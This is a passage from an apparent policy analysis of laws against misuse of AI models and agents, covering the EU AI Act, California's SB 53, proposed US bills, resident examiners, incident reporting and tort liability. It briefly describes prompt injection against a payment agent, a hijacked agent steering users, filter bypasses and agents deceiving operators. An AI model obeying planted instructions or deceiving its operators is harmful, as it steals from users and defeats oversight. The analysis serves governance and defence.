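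Under the code, a developer tests the model with tools attached, as an agent would use it. The developer also models how an attack might unfold, estimates the harm, and brings in independent evaluators. It then decides whether the risk is acceptable, leaving a safety margin for what the tests may have missed. If the risk is too high, the developer must restrict the model or hold it back, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment. Other commitments cover theft of the weights, including by the developer's own staff.

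These steps are fairly specific, but the developer largely decides how much risk is acceptable, so two developers could both follow the code and release similar models with quite different protection.

### Setting a result

If the law requires a result, a company can choose the cheapest effective method and change it when attackers adapt. But results are hard to measure, because any figure for the harm a safeguard prevents depends mostly on guesses. A strict requirement such as "no misuse" would force companies to refuse almost every request. A loose one leaves the regulator and the company to argue over each case, as with the "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" that Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires for the most capable models.

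Article 15 of the Act requires "high-risk" AI systems to be "resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties" to change how they work by exploiting their vulnerabilities. An outsider who plants an instruction in a repair ticket fits this description well, but a fraudster with his own paid account fits poorly because he has permission to use the system. A thief with a stolen key is unauthorised, but if he found the key in a public software package, he may not have exploited a vulnerability in the AI system. Gardhouse and colleagues read the article's robustness requirement more broadly, as covering users who deliberately try to get around safeguards.

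Article 9 of the Act fills part of this gap by requiring the provider, the company that puts a high-risk system on the market, to assess the risks from "reasonably foreseeable misuse". Article 3 defines this as use outside the system's intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. The definition doesn't require malice, so it also covers honest mistakes.

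More kinds of misuse become foreseeable as developers publish the cases they find. Before November 2025, a company might have argued that nobody could expect an AI agent to carry out most of an espionage campaign. That argument has been much harder to make since Anthropic reported such a campaign.

The reference to "intended purpose" creates a different problem. Suppose a company sells an assistant for writing business emails, and a fraudster uses it to write emails that help him steal. He is using it for the task the company intended. A regulator could argue that the intended purpose is honest business email, but the definition doesn't settle the point. Article 9 is also limited to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information.

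Articles 9 and 15 apply only to high-risk systems. These are systems that are products, or safety components of products, covered by certain EU safety laws, and systems intended for use in eight listed areas, such as education and the administration of justice. The letting agency's payment agent is probably not high-risk. The status of general-purpose systems is less clear. In draft guidelines from May 2026, the European Commission proposed treating them as high-risk unless the provider excludes high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer alone would not be enough if those materials suggest that such uses are feasible and foreseeable.

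These duties have not started, even for systems that clearly qualify. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Many of the high-risk duties were due to begin six days later.

| Duty | Original start | Start after the amendment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Article 55, for the most capable general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
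| Articles 9 and 15, for the eight listed areas | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 9 and 15, for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| New bans on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

The National Law Review gives the change for the listed areas, and the Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* gives the date of the new bans. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the amendment, the amendment rolled back nothing already in force. Developers of the strongest models therefore have binding duties against misuse under EU law, but a company that builds a high-risk system on top of one of these models has at least another year to comply.

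### Making a published plan binding

California's SB 53 requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework, according to the statute's text in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12*. The framework must cover matters such as the developer's thresholds for dangerous abilities and its use of national and international standards. These frameworks were voluntary before the law, but a developer that ignores its own framework now breaks state law. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025). SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026.

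A law that holds companies to their own safety plans lets the people who know the system best choose the safeguards and revise them without waiting for the legislature. Outsiders can also compare different companies' plans. Even if a regulator doesn't know which safeguard is best, it can notice when a company has abandoned the one it promised.

The law penalises precise promises more than vague ones. Suppose one developer promises to suspend any account within 24 hours of confirming an attack, and another promises to "take appropriate action". If both take three days to suspend an account, only the first has clearly broken its plan, so a careful lawyer would advise it to use vaguer wording. Developers can also weaken their plans, as long as they publish and justify significant changes.

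In September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and others wrote to Senate leaders to ask for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits. They argued that AI companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules that protect public safety", and cited whistleblower accounts and that summer's incidents with AI agents as evidence that voluntary measures fall short.

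The proposal depends on whether a government could write better standards. In 2024, Schuett and colleagues assumed that regulators had limited expertise and were better at judging a company's practices than at setting detailed rules. That assumption is weaker now that government institutes in Britain and the United States have tested several leading models. A reasonable compromise would be for the government to specify the attacks that every plan must withstand and let the developer choose the methods.

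Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* allows developers to redact text from a published plan to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify what they removed, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full version for five years. Some redaction is sensible, because an exact description of a filter would help people get around it.

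SB 53 also covers only a small part of the misuse described so far. Its framework duty applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million and to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The duty covers catastrophic risks, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage, so a developer could comply without mentioning romance scams. In its findings, published in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies may also pose catastrophic risks in future and require further legislation.

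### Imposing a duty of care

A duty of care covers dangers that nobody thought to list. A developer that learns of a new trick that defeats its filter can't defend itself by saying the filter met last year's standard.

In September 2026, US senators were negotiating a bill that could require AI firms to mitigate known major risks. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported that the bill would make technology companies responsible for designing safe AI products. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that it would apply to the most capable models and override state AI laws, which could include SB 53. ARI and its co-signatories asked Congress to let states go further than the federal minimum.

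The negotiators had published no text, and the reports differ on how broad the duty would be. Stan describes a duty to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, while Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) describes a duty to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. A developer whose model writes romance scams might breach the second duty but almost certainly not the first.

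The word "reasonable" also needs some content. In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand expressed the idea as a formula. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that an outsider hijacks a company's payment agent and steals €200,000 of its clients' money. The expected loss is €4,000 a year. A spending cap that prevents half of it is worth having if it costs less than €2,000 a year, including the trouble it causes when it delays honest payments.

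The calculation is much less helpful for catastrophic misuse. For almost any expensive safeguard, experts whose estimates of P differ by a factor of a hundred can honestly disagree about whether it is required. A company may then do too little, or block large amounts of lawful work to protect itself in court. Judges and juries also decide after the harm has happened, when the danger looks more obvious than it did beforehand.

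The Senate talks had stalled by late September. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that the committee would not act before the November election. Ted Cruz, its chair, said the committee could take up the bill only in the weeks between the election and the new Congress. In October, the committee's senior Democrat announced a separate plan for catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

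### Why misuse of agents is harder to cover

Much of the danger from an AI agent comes from choices made after the model's release, such as which tools and bank accounts the agent can use. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that at that stage "the AI Act addresses misuse only indirectly". They consider the Act's duties on developers of the most capable models much more demanding.

The argument starts with the model's developer, which has the most influence over an agent because it decides when to release new abilities and who gets them. But the developer can't foresee every combination of tools and settings in which its customers will use the model. The company that builds the agent has to meet Articles 9 and 15 of the EU AI Act only if the agent is high-risk. Even then, the weaknesses listed in Article 15 mostly involve tampering with training data, the model or its inputs, and do not include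 a series of harmless-looking actions that together amount to a theft.

The business that deploys the agent has the lightest duties, although it chooses the agent's permissions. If the system is high-risk, the business mainly has to follow its instructions for use, keep logs and monitor it. Other provisions restrict a few specific uses, such as manipulation and deepfakes.

Suppose the letting agency's agent did count as high-risk. The agency would then break the law if it left off a payment cap that the builder's instructions required. But if the instructions didn't mention caps, the agency could follow them exactly and still lose its tenants' deposits to an attacker who planted one sentence in text the agent reads. The agency's legal duty therefore depends on what the builder included in the instructions, which depends partly on what the model's developer disclosed.

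Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that the Code of Practice solves this problem, because filters and refusals work best against a single harmful request. They imagine a hijacked agent that gives sensible advice on money or health while gradually steering the user towards choices that suit the attacker. No single exchange looks wrong, and outside evaluators who test only at set intervals could miss the pattern. Gardhouse and colleagues find the code's limits on access more promising, but those limits give the developer no control over how approved customers build their agents.

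This analysis is based on legal texts, most of which authorities have not yet had the chance to apply to agents. Other laws also bind the letting agency. EU data protection law, for example, requires it to secure tenants' data whether or not it uses AI. Payment law helps less because it focuses on checking that the customer authorised a payment, and here the agency's own agent sends the fraudulent payment with valid credentials.

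### Voluntary guidance from NIST

The US government has also published detailed, voluntary guidance on misuse. The U.S. AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), wrote *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), also called NIST AI 800-1. The latest version appears to be the second public draft, from January 2025, on which NIST invited comments until that March (*Guidelines*, 2024). NIST has since issued further documents in the series, such as AI 800-4.

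The draft concerns the risk a model adds beyond what people could already do. It advises developers to match their safeguards to that risk and to gather evidence that a safeguard works before relying on it. It also advises them to consider a margin of safety, larger when the harm would be more severe or the estimate is less certain. Firms that adapt someone else's model should start from the original developer's information and then manage the risks of their own product.

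The draft also recommends that developers promise not to sue or restrict researchers who test safeguards in good faith and follow the developer's disclosure policy. It suggests that developers consider giving vetted researchers versions of their AI systems with fewer safeguards.

Many of its recommendations start with the word "consider", so a legislature couldn't simply copy them into a statute. They could still gain some legal force. A court deciding what was reasonable may look at official guidance. SB 53 also already requires large developers to explain how they use national standards, though a draft may not count as one.

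### A model clause

A workable law would probably combine these forms, with a general duty as its base and a specific rule wherever the right measure is clear. A short clause might read:

1. Scope. This section applies to any business that supplies an AI system or model to others, or uses an AI agent to act for it, to the extent that the business controls who may use it, what it answers or what it may do.
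2. Protected interest. The business must protect other people from death, serious injury, and serious loss of money or personal data through deliberate misuse by outsiders.
3. Level of safeguard. The business must take reasonable steps, considering how likely and severe the foreseeable misuse is, how much risk the system adds, and the burden on lawful users. It must test that these steps work. Any agent that can make payments must have a limit on their total that the agent can't change.
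4. Updating. The business must review its safeguards every year. If it learns of a serious way around them, it must act without delay, and within 30 days at the latest.
5. Vetted work. The business may relax a safeguard for people whose identity, purpose and permission to do the work it has checked, but only for that work.

For a general chatbot with 100 million users, the clause would require roughly what the leading developers already do, such as filtering dangerous requests and looking for patterns across accounts. It would also change how they count mistakes. When Anthropic's filter blocks a lawful penetration test, the company doesn't count this as a false positive if the filter was meant to block such work. Under paragraph 3, the block would count as a burden on a lawful user, which Anthropic would have to justify.

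The clause covers fraud too broadly. A romance scam can cause serious loss, but a scammer's love letter can look identical to an honest one. A nervous developer might block its system from writing love letters, or require a passport from everyone who asks for a letter. For fraud, the duty should apply only when the developer has stronger evidence, such as one account sending the same declaration of love to 300 people.

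The protected interest is too narrow for some of the worst cases. It includes life, money and personal data but not political freedom, so the law might not cover the tools for identifying and profiling Iranians. A legislature could fairly safely add unlawful surveillance to the harms covered. Adding disinformation would be riskier, because a government could use the law to pressure developers into blocking its critics.

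The vetting paragraph also gives no rights to the person seeking access. A developer may relax its filters for a qualified penetration tester, but it can refuse without giving a reason. Requiring the developer to give reasons and provide a second review would help the tester with little added burden, but a right to access could force the developer to admit an applicant it still distrusts.

The clause gives the letting agency clearer instructions than the AI Act would. The agency has to cap the agent's total payments, and the general duty covers the tenant list, which a payment cap does not protect. Because the clause protects only other people, the agency may risk its own money but not its tenants' deposits.

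The model's developer, the agent's builder and the agency each control part of this system, so each has a duty for its own part. But each may assume that another has dealt with planted instructions. The clause should therefore also require suppliers to tell their customers which safeguards they have tested and which ones the customer must set. It should let the smallest users rely on a certificate from the supplier, because a plumber whose agent pays four bills a month can't sensibly test it against attackers.

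The 30-day limit suits a developer that has to retrain a classifier, but it is far too long for cancelling a stolen key, which the agency can do in a minute. The duty to act without delay covers stolen keys, although a company will be tempted to treat 30 days as the normal response time.

Suppose a firm of five people adapts an open-weight model to advise farmers on pesticides. If the firm hosts the model, it can check who its customers are and filter questions about poisoning people. It probably can't afford expert red-teaming, and a principle such as "reasonable steps" gives it little guidance on how much testing is enough. The regulator could publish a short list of measures for small firms and treat any firm that follows them as compliant. The list would need regular updating, but the firm would know how to comply.

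If the firm publishes its adapted weights instead, it has almost no control once someone downloads them, so its last chance to prevent misuse is when it decides whether to publish. The clause should explicitly cover that decision, and the firm should compare its version with the original model, which anyone can already download. If the new version is only better at identifying crop diseases, it adds almost no risk. But the firm may have to keep the weights private if the adaptation has taught the model more about making toxic chemicals or weakened its refusals, which can happen by accident.

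The clause covers only businesses, so it does not apply to a hobbyist who removes a model's safeguards and uploads the result for free. A version that covered individuals would be easy to write, but it would also affect students and researchers who share harmless models, and a regulator would struggle to find an anonymous uploader in another country.

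## Supervision by outside bodies

A law that requires reasonable safeguards leaves each company to judge whether its own are reasonable, at least until something goes wrong. An outside body can check that judgement if it has the right powers, which may include receiving reports of problems, inspecting the company, ordering a correction, or stopping a system. A body can have one of these powers without the others, and what it can learn about misuse depends on which ones it has.

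| Power | Main holders in late 2026 | Trigger | What it can reveal about misuse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Being told | California and the European Commission, with similar laws in New York and Illinois | An incident that fits a legal definition | Cases the developer has noticed |
| Looking inside | The Commission; US government testers, if the developer agrees | Doubts about compliance or a suspected risk; in the US, a planned release | How well safeguards hold and how much traffic the developer monitors |
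| Ordering a correction | The Commission | A breach, or serious concern after an evaluation | Whether the developer fixes known weaknesses |
| Stopping a system | The Commission; the US Commerce Department, through export controls | As for corrections in the EU; a national security judgement in the US | Very little, because the order relies on what others have found |

### Reports of incidents

Under SB 53, developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's law allows 72 hours for reporting, and Illinois has passed a similar law. In the EU, developers of the most capable models must report serious incidents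 to the AI Office. The Code of Practice sets deadlines ranging from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms.

The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes SB 53 as a response to an "evidence dilemma", in which legislators may lock in measures that don't work if they act early, or leave society exposed if they wait. The law therefore makes companies produce evidence that later laws can use. But most of the misuse cases that developers have published would probably not qualify as critical safety incidents under the law. Even the Tumbler Ridge shooting, with eight deaths, falls far below SB 53's threshold for a catastrophe.

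Incident reports also contain only what the developer has noticed. Suppose two developers each have 100 serious cases of misuse a year, and one detects 60 while the other detects 10. A regulator comparing their reports would wrongly conclude that the second developer runs the safer service.

Employees could correct that impression, since the people who review flagged accounts know which patterns the company ignores. The first version of the FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representative Lori Trahan published in July, included a confidential channel for incident reports, open to "a frontier developer or member of the public". *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* pointed out that this version had no protection for whistleblowers, so an employee could lose their job for using the channel.

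### Looking inside the company

The European Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, and if these don't show whether a developer complies, it can evaluate the model, with access that may extend to source code. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk, for example after a warning from the scientific panel that advises it. The Commission can fine a developer that breaches its duties or refuses access up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

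The power to demand documents may be more useful against misuse than the power to test. The Commission could use documents to find out how many accounts a developer has closed for cyberattacks, how long each had been active, and what share of traffic the monitors cover. Developers' public reports mostly leave these figures out.

US government testers need the developer's agreement to review a model. In the first week of June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to voluntarily submit their most capable models for a 30-day review (Bloomberg Government, *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). According to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026), the order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing before release. In August, *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that the White House had since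 decided not to publish its framework for evaluating the models. The review can establish whether testers get past the safeguards, but it can't measure how real users behave because it takes place before release.

The White House's SI Force has since gone further and given developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). It is less clear what the auditors will measure. In June, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that the most important requirements in OpenAI's proposed federal law, including outside audits and evaluations of severe risks, relied on "methodologies and deliverables that do not yet exist". An auditor can still check whether a company follows its own procedures, but certifying that the safeguards are adequate requires an agreed test, and the GAO's covert tests suggest that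 a fixed set of prompts would be a poor one.

### The federal proposals

Several proposals in Congress would require outside examination. On November 19, 2026, three members of the House released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) lists safety frameworks, incident reporting, civil penalties and emergency authority to stop dangerous models. A discussion draft followed about two weeks later. Also on November 19, Trahan announced an updated FRONTIER Act (Targeted News Service). In the Senate, Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act.

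In October, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published an AI governance framework without legislative text. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) calls for specialised standards for open-source models to reduce catastrophic misuse. In Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), a committee aide said that testing whether AI systems can help with biological or nuclear weapons might need the government's national security experts, while outside testers might be better at checking whether agents deceive their operators.

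An unsigned proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), would have federal agencies sort models into hazard levels, each with its own required safeguards, and place federal examiners inside the leading companies.

| Proposal | Who examines the model | Main condition for release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the company | Government safety standards; the Commerce Secretary can block a release |
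| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | A federal licence |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal standards, but the government can block dangerous models |
| Cantwell's framework | Government and independent experts | An independent audit against federal standards |
| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | Resident federal examiners | Safeguards that match the model's hazard level |

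In their September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation and its co-signatories asked for binding government standards and for independent examination of models both before companies use them internally and before release. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to meeting these demands. The revised FRONTIER Act lacks binding federal standards, which were the main demand.

The signatories also wanted stronger state laws to stand, and according to Hashim and colleagues, none of the three bills would override them. The libertarian Cato Institute objects to leaving such laws in place. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, Londono (2026) argues that a federal framework could benefit consumers and industry only if it replaces state rules, because a patchwork of them is "costly, confusing, and self-defeating".

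That objection has some force for incident reporting. A company hit by one serious attack may have to report it to California within 15 days, to New York within 72 hours and to the EU in as little as two days, under different definitions. Congress could remove much of this extra work by requiring every regulator to accept the same form, without taking power away from the states. The objection is stronger when states set conflicting technical standards, since a developer would rather not run a different filter for each state.

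### Resident examiners

A resident examiner works at the company permanently, whereas most audits last days or weeks. Leicht supports this arrangement in *Send Them In*, arguing that many of the worst risks come from decisions inside a company, such as how to set up a training run, and that the time to intervene may be long before release. Leicht proposes that a few people from an outside organisation read the company's internal chat, look through its logs and interview executives.

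Americans for Responsible Innovation worked out the details in *The Frontier Scenario*, a fictional year at a company called Unicorn AI. It goes roughly like this:

1. Unicorn passes a legal threshold for computing power and spending, and files a safety framework within 60 days.
2. A team of 10 to 12 federal examiners moves in. They can read internal evaluations, red-team reports and records of who escalated which concerns, but they don't approve products or research.
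3. Unicorn gives 45 days' notice before it uses a new model internally. Specialists from a national laboratory then have 30 days to test a version without safeguards.
4. The specialists get further with cyberattacks than Unicorn's own testers did, far enough to cross a threshold in Unicorn's framework.
5. The head of the resident team sends a findings letter. Unicorn has seven days to answer with a plan, and it holds the model back while it adds safeguards and repeats its tests.

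An advocate of the idea wrote the scenario as an illustration, so it can't show that the system would work. But it shows the kind of thing examiners would notice by staying, such as an evaluation that used to take six weeks suddenly taking two.

Resident examiners would have the same advantage in supervising defenses against misuse. They could notice that reviewers now spend five minutes on a flagged account instead of twenty, or that the company has raised a filter's threshold to please customers. Before Anthropic let some business customers use Fable without stored records for nearly three months, examiners could have asked how much less misuse the company expected to detect.

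However, the scenario concentrates on what the model can do. Testing a version without safeguards is sensible for that purpose, but it provides no evidence of how well the safeguards withstand outsiders. The records available to the examiners also don't include users' requests or the monitoring team's closed cases. An examination designed to find misuse would need both, plus tests of the finished service.

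It would also need far more money than the government's testing centre has now. In June, the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026) put the centre's budget at $15 million a year and described a proposal to raise it to $100 million. Unicorn is the twelfth company to come under the imaginary law. A team of 10 to 12 examiners for each company would require 120 to 144 people. At $300,000 each, they would cost $36 million to $43 million a year, not including the cost of testing models.

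### What carries over from banks and nuclear plants

Supporters of resident examiners often compare them to inspectors at nuclear plants and the supervisors the Federal Reserve places in the largest American banks.

The nuclear comparison works best for a model's weights. While the developer keeps them private, they are stored in a limited number of places, as nuclear material is, and an inspector can check who has access and whether anyone could copy them. The comparison works less well for misuse of the running service. The hazard of uranium or a pathogen depends largely on its physical properties, so *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* can point to existing hazard categories for nuclear sites and laboratories. A model's hazard also depends on its filters, tools and users. Fable and Mythos are the same model, but a stranger using Fable presents quite a different risk from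 a vetted power company using Mythos. A hazard level would therefore have to apply to the model together with its safeguards and the people who can use it.

Banks are a closer match because, as with AI systems, their customers can cause the harm. A money launderer is an outsider who uses a bank's ordinary services for crime. Bank supervisors can't find every launderer, so they check whether the bank's own system can detect them. These checks can reveal a major failure without identifying any launderers. When TD Bank pleaded guilty in the United States in 2024, prosecutors said it had left about 92% of its transaction volume unmonitored for more than six years.

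An AI examiner has to work much the same way. In the earlier example, a service receives 10 million requests a day, 10 of them malicious. Twelve examiners who each read 200 random requests a day would come across a malicious one about every 14 months, and might not recognise it. They would learn much more by measuring the share of traffic the monitors cover and by planting misuse of their own. If they ran 200 test accounts and the developer caught 150, they could estimate that the developer catches 75% of that kind of misuse, plus or minus about six percentage points. The estimate would apply to real offenders only if they behaved like the examiners.

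The comparison with banks fails in three places:

- The law requires banks to keep records of payments for years, while developers delete many requests after 30 days.
- Under Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the customer holds the records. An examiner at Anthropic's office would need legal power over the customer to read them, and the customer may be a hospital or, in a bad case, an extortion gang.
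- Banks send reports of suspicious transactions to a national agency, which can connect payments that pass through several banks. A group that spreads an operation over Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT may look harmless to an examiner who works at only one of the three companies.

A central team that compared serious cases across developers could fix much of the last problem. The other two are harder to solve without storing more of everyone's private requests, which hospitals, banks and law firms fought to avoid.

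### Orders to correct and orders to stop

Supervisors with access and good judgement can still fail if no one fixes the weaknesses they report. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that supervisors had not done enough to make the bank fix its problems quickly.

In the EU, the Commission can require a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. For most misuse, ordering the developer to correct the problem is better than restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model, because the order can be narrow. For instance, the Commission could tell a developer to extend its monitoring to traffic it had left out, which lawful customers might never notice.

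An order to shut down a service blocks its lawful users as well as its malicious ones. Suppose the service with 10 million requests a day already blocks nine of the ten malicious requests it receives each day. Shutting it down would prevent one more malicious request a day and turn away almost 10 million lawful ones. That could be worthwhile if the remaining request might help someone start an epidemic, but hardly if it might help someone commit fraud.

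The United States government had in effect stopped the use of a deployed model before Congress settled who should have the power to do so. On June 12, 2026, after Amazon's researchers had found a way around Fable 5's filters, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which notifies a single company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Mills reports that the letter covered Mythos and Fable, and that the United States had never before applied export controls directly to a model's weights. Anthropic withdrew both models. The government later narrowed the order by letting selected American organisations resume using Mythos 5, and Anthropic restored both models on July 1.

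California's reporting duty would probably not have revealed the bypass, because a newly discovered bypass that has harmed nobody would not normally be a critical safety incident under SB 53.

Export controls are also poorly suited to preventing misuse, because they restrict what foreigners receive, and an American fraudster can do just as much harm with the same model. They can take effect within days, which helps when a bypass is spreading, but the criteria need not be public. In August, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) wrote that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". Hashim and colleagues consider the MONITOR Act's licensing system a formal version of what the administration already does.

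Members of Congress have proposed several explicit powers to stop AI models. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a July House bill, unveiled after an incident with OpenAI's agents, that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. The July version of the FRONTIER Act set out more procedure. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), a developer that received an emergency order could seek a fast hearing, at which the Commerce Secretary would have to justify the order. Courts could review the order, and Congress would receive a copy. Violations could cost up to $10 million a day. Federal officials could not use any other power to restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk, which would probably have ruled out using export controls on that ground.

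These protections matter because a mistaken stop order is expensive and a company can't recover lost weeks. But they could also delay an order, so it makes sense to let the order take effect first and hold the hearing a few days later. The SAFE AI Act draft would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers almost immediately, but Hashim and colleagues note that most of its other measures would start only after 18 months. Until then, the government could stop a model but would have no resident evaluators to help it decide when to stop one.

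### Misuse that nobody reports

The surveillance platform that a consultant built for Mali's state intelligence service is a hard case for any reporting system. The people whose phones it monitors have no way to know about it, and the consultant and the intelligence service had no reason to complain. Anthropic knew about the work and chose to disclose it publicly, but whether a law would have required a report depends on how that law defines an incident.

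| Definition | What it covers | Would it catch the platform? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Critical safety incident" in SB 53 | Catastrophic harm; death or injury after someone tampers with or steals the weights, or after loss of control; some cases in which a model deceives its developer | No |
| "Serious incident" in the EU AI Act | An incident or malfunction that leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | Probably not |
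| "AI incident" as defined by the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries | Harm from the development, use or malfunction of AI, including violations of human rights | Yes, once the surveillance violates someone's rights |
| "AI hazard" as defined by the OECD | An event that could plausibly lead to an AI incident | Yes, as soon as the developer discovers the work |

The EU definition doesn't clearly cover this case. Claude did not malfunction, because it wrote the software that the consultant wanted, and "incident" is a strained word for months of successful engineering. The part about fundamental rights doesn't help, since EU law doesn't bind Mali's intelligence service. The definition also requires that the harm has already happened, so a developer that bans someone halfway through planning an attack may have nothing to report, although a warning would be most useful at that stage.

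The OECD's definitions are much better suited to misuse, but they are meant for collecting statistics and impose no duty on anyone. A legal duty to report every "AI hazard" would also produce a very large number of reports, because almost any phishing email could plausibly lead to harm.

A workable definition could require the developer to report whenever one of its own trained reviewers confirms that someone deliberately used its system for work that could cause serious harm, whether or not any harm has followed. This would have covered the Malian platform by the time Anthropic banned the consultant. It would exclude automatic bans for spam, and the reviewer would not have to prove what happened after the user left.

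The report also has to go to a body that isn't behind the misuse. If the law required developers to notify the authorities in the user's country, Anthropic would have had to warn the Malian state about the state's own surveillance programme. Sending reports to a regulator in the developer's home country avoids this, except when that country's own agencies are behind the misuse. A second recipient, such as a legislative committee or a court, could receive the reports in those cases.

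A duty to report that depends on confirmed findings gives a developer a reason to confirm less. It could hire fewer reviewers, close cases early or stop investigating certain regions. Examiners can check for this by planting accounts, though changing the definition can't solve it. If the results suggest that a developer catches three in four serious cases, and it reports 30 in a year, it has probably missed about 10 more. The number will be higher if real offenders hide better than the examiners did.

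## Who pays when a malicious user does harm

When a regulator fines a developer, the money goes to the state, so people hurt by the misuse have to sue for compensation. They can sue the criminal, but he may be abroad, in prison or broke, and many victims never learn his name. The company whose AI system he used is easier to find and can usually pay.

Whether the AI company should pay is less obvious, because the criminal chose to do the harm and the company probably prohibited it. Howell (2024), in *Regulating AI, Hypothetically and in Reality*, compares the company to a car maker that has to pay because someone drove a suicide bomber to a crowded market in one of its cars. Howell argues that a law requiring such payments would lead AI makers to release only what they could strictly control, which would harm open-source AI most.

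This is a good objection to making developers pay for everything their users do, but courts usually make a company pay only if it was careless or its product was defective. A developer that hosts its model also has far more control over how its product is used than a car maker does, because it processes every request.

### Negligence and someone else's crime

According to Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, negligence is the only kind of tort (civil wrong) that clearly applies to AI developers under current US law. To win, a victim has to prove four things:

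1. Duty. The developer owed the victim reasonable care. People whose activities create a foreseeable risk of physical injury normally owe this duty, but it covers purely financial or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances.
2. Breach. The developer took less care than a reasonable company would have.
3. Causation. The harm would not have happened without the breach, and the connection between them is close enough.
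4. Damage. The victim suffered a loss that the law compensates.

A deliberate crime by someone else often breaks the chain of causation between a developer's conduct and the harm, but not if the risk of that crime is what made the conduct careless. *Intervening Wrongdoing in Tort* (Goldberg and Zipursky, 2009) gives the example of Owen, who hands his car keys to Duncan, knowing that Duncan is very drunk. Duncan then runs over Petra. Owen can't escape liability by blaming Duncan, because the danger of drunk driving is the reason he should have kept the keys. If Duncan had used the car to rob a bank instead, Owen would probably not be liable to the bank.

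California courts apply a similar rule. Someone else's crime normally frees a careless party from liability unless the crime was a particular, foreseeable hazard to a foreseeable group of people, according to Justia's *CACI No. 433. Affirmative Defense*, a standard jury instruction with notes on past cases. If a developer switches off its chemical weapons filter to save money and a user then gasses a crowd, the developer can't claim the attack was unforeseeable.

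It is harder to prove that the attack would have failed without the developer's carelessness. The usual standard of proof is "more likely than not". In the earlier uplift example, 0.5% of attackers succeed without AI and 2% succeed with it, so three quarters of the successful attackers who used AI would have failed without it. That meets the standard. If AI raised the success rate only to 0.9%, the share would be 44%, and an average victim would lose the case. The AI has to more than double the attacker's chance of success, unless there is better evidence about the particular attacker, such as a chat log in which he complains of months of failure.

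### Gun makers, Twitter and aiding a crime

The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005 gives American gun makers a protection that AI developers lack. It bars most civil suits against gun makers and dealers over crimes that other people commit with their guns, with exceptions such as when a seller supplies a gun to someone likely to misuse it. Congress would have had little need for this law if a criminal's act always freed the maker from liability.

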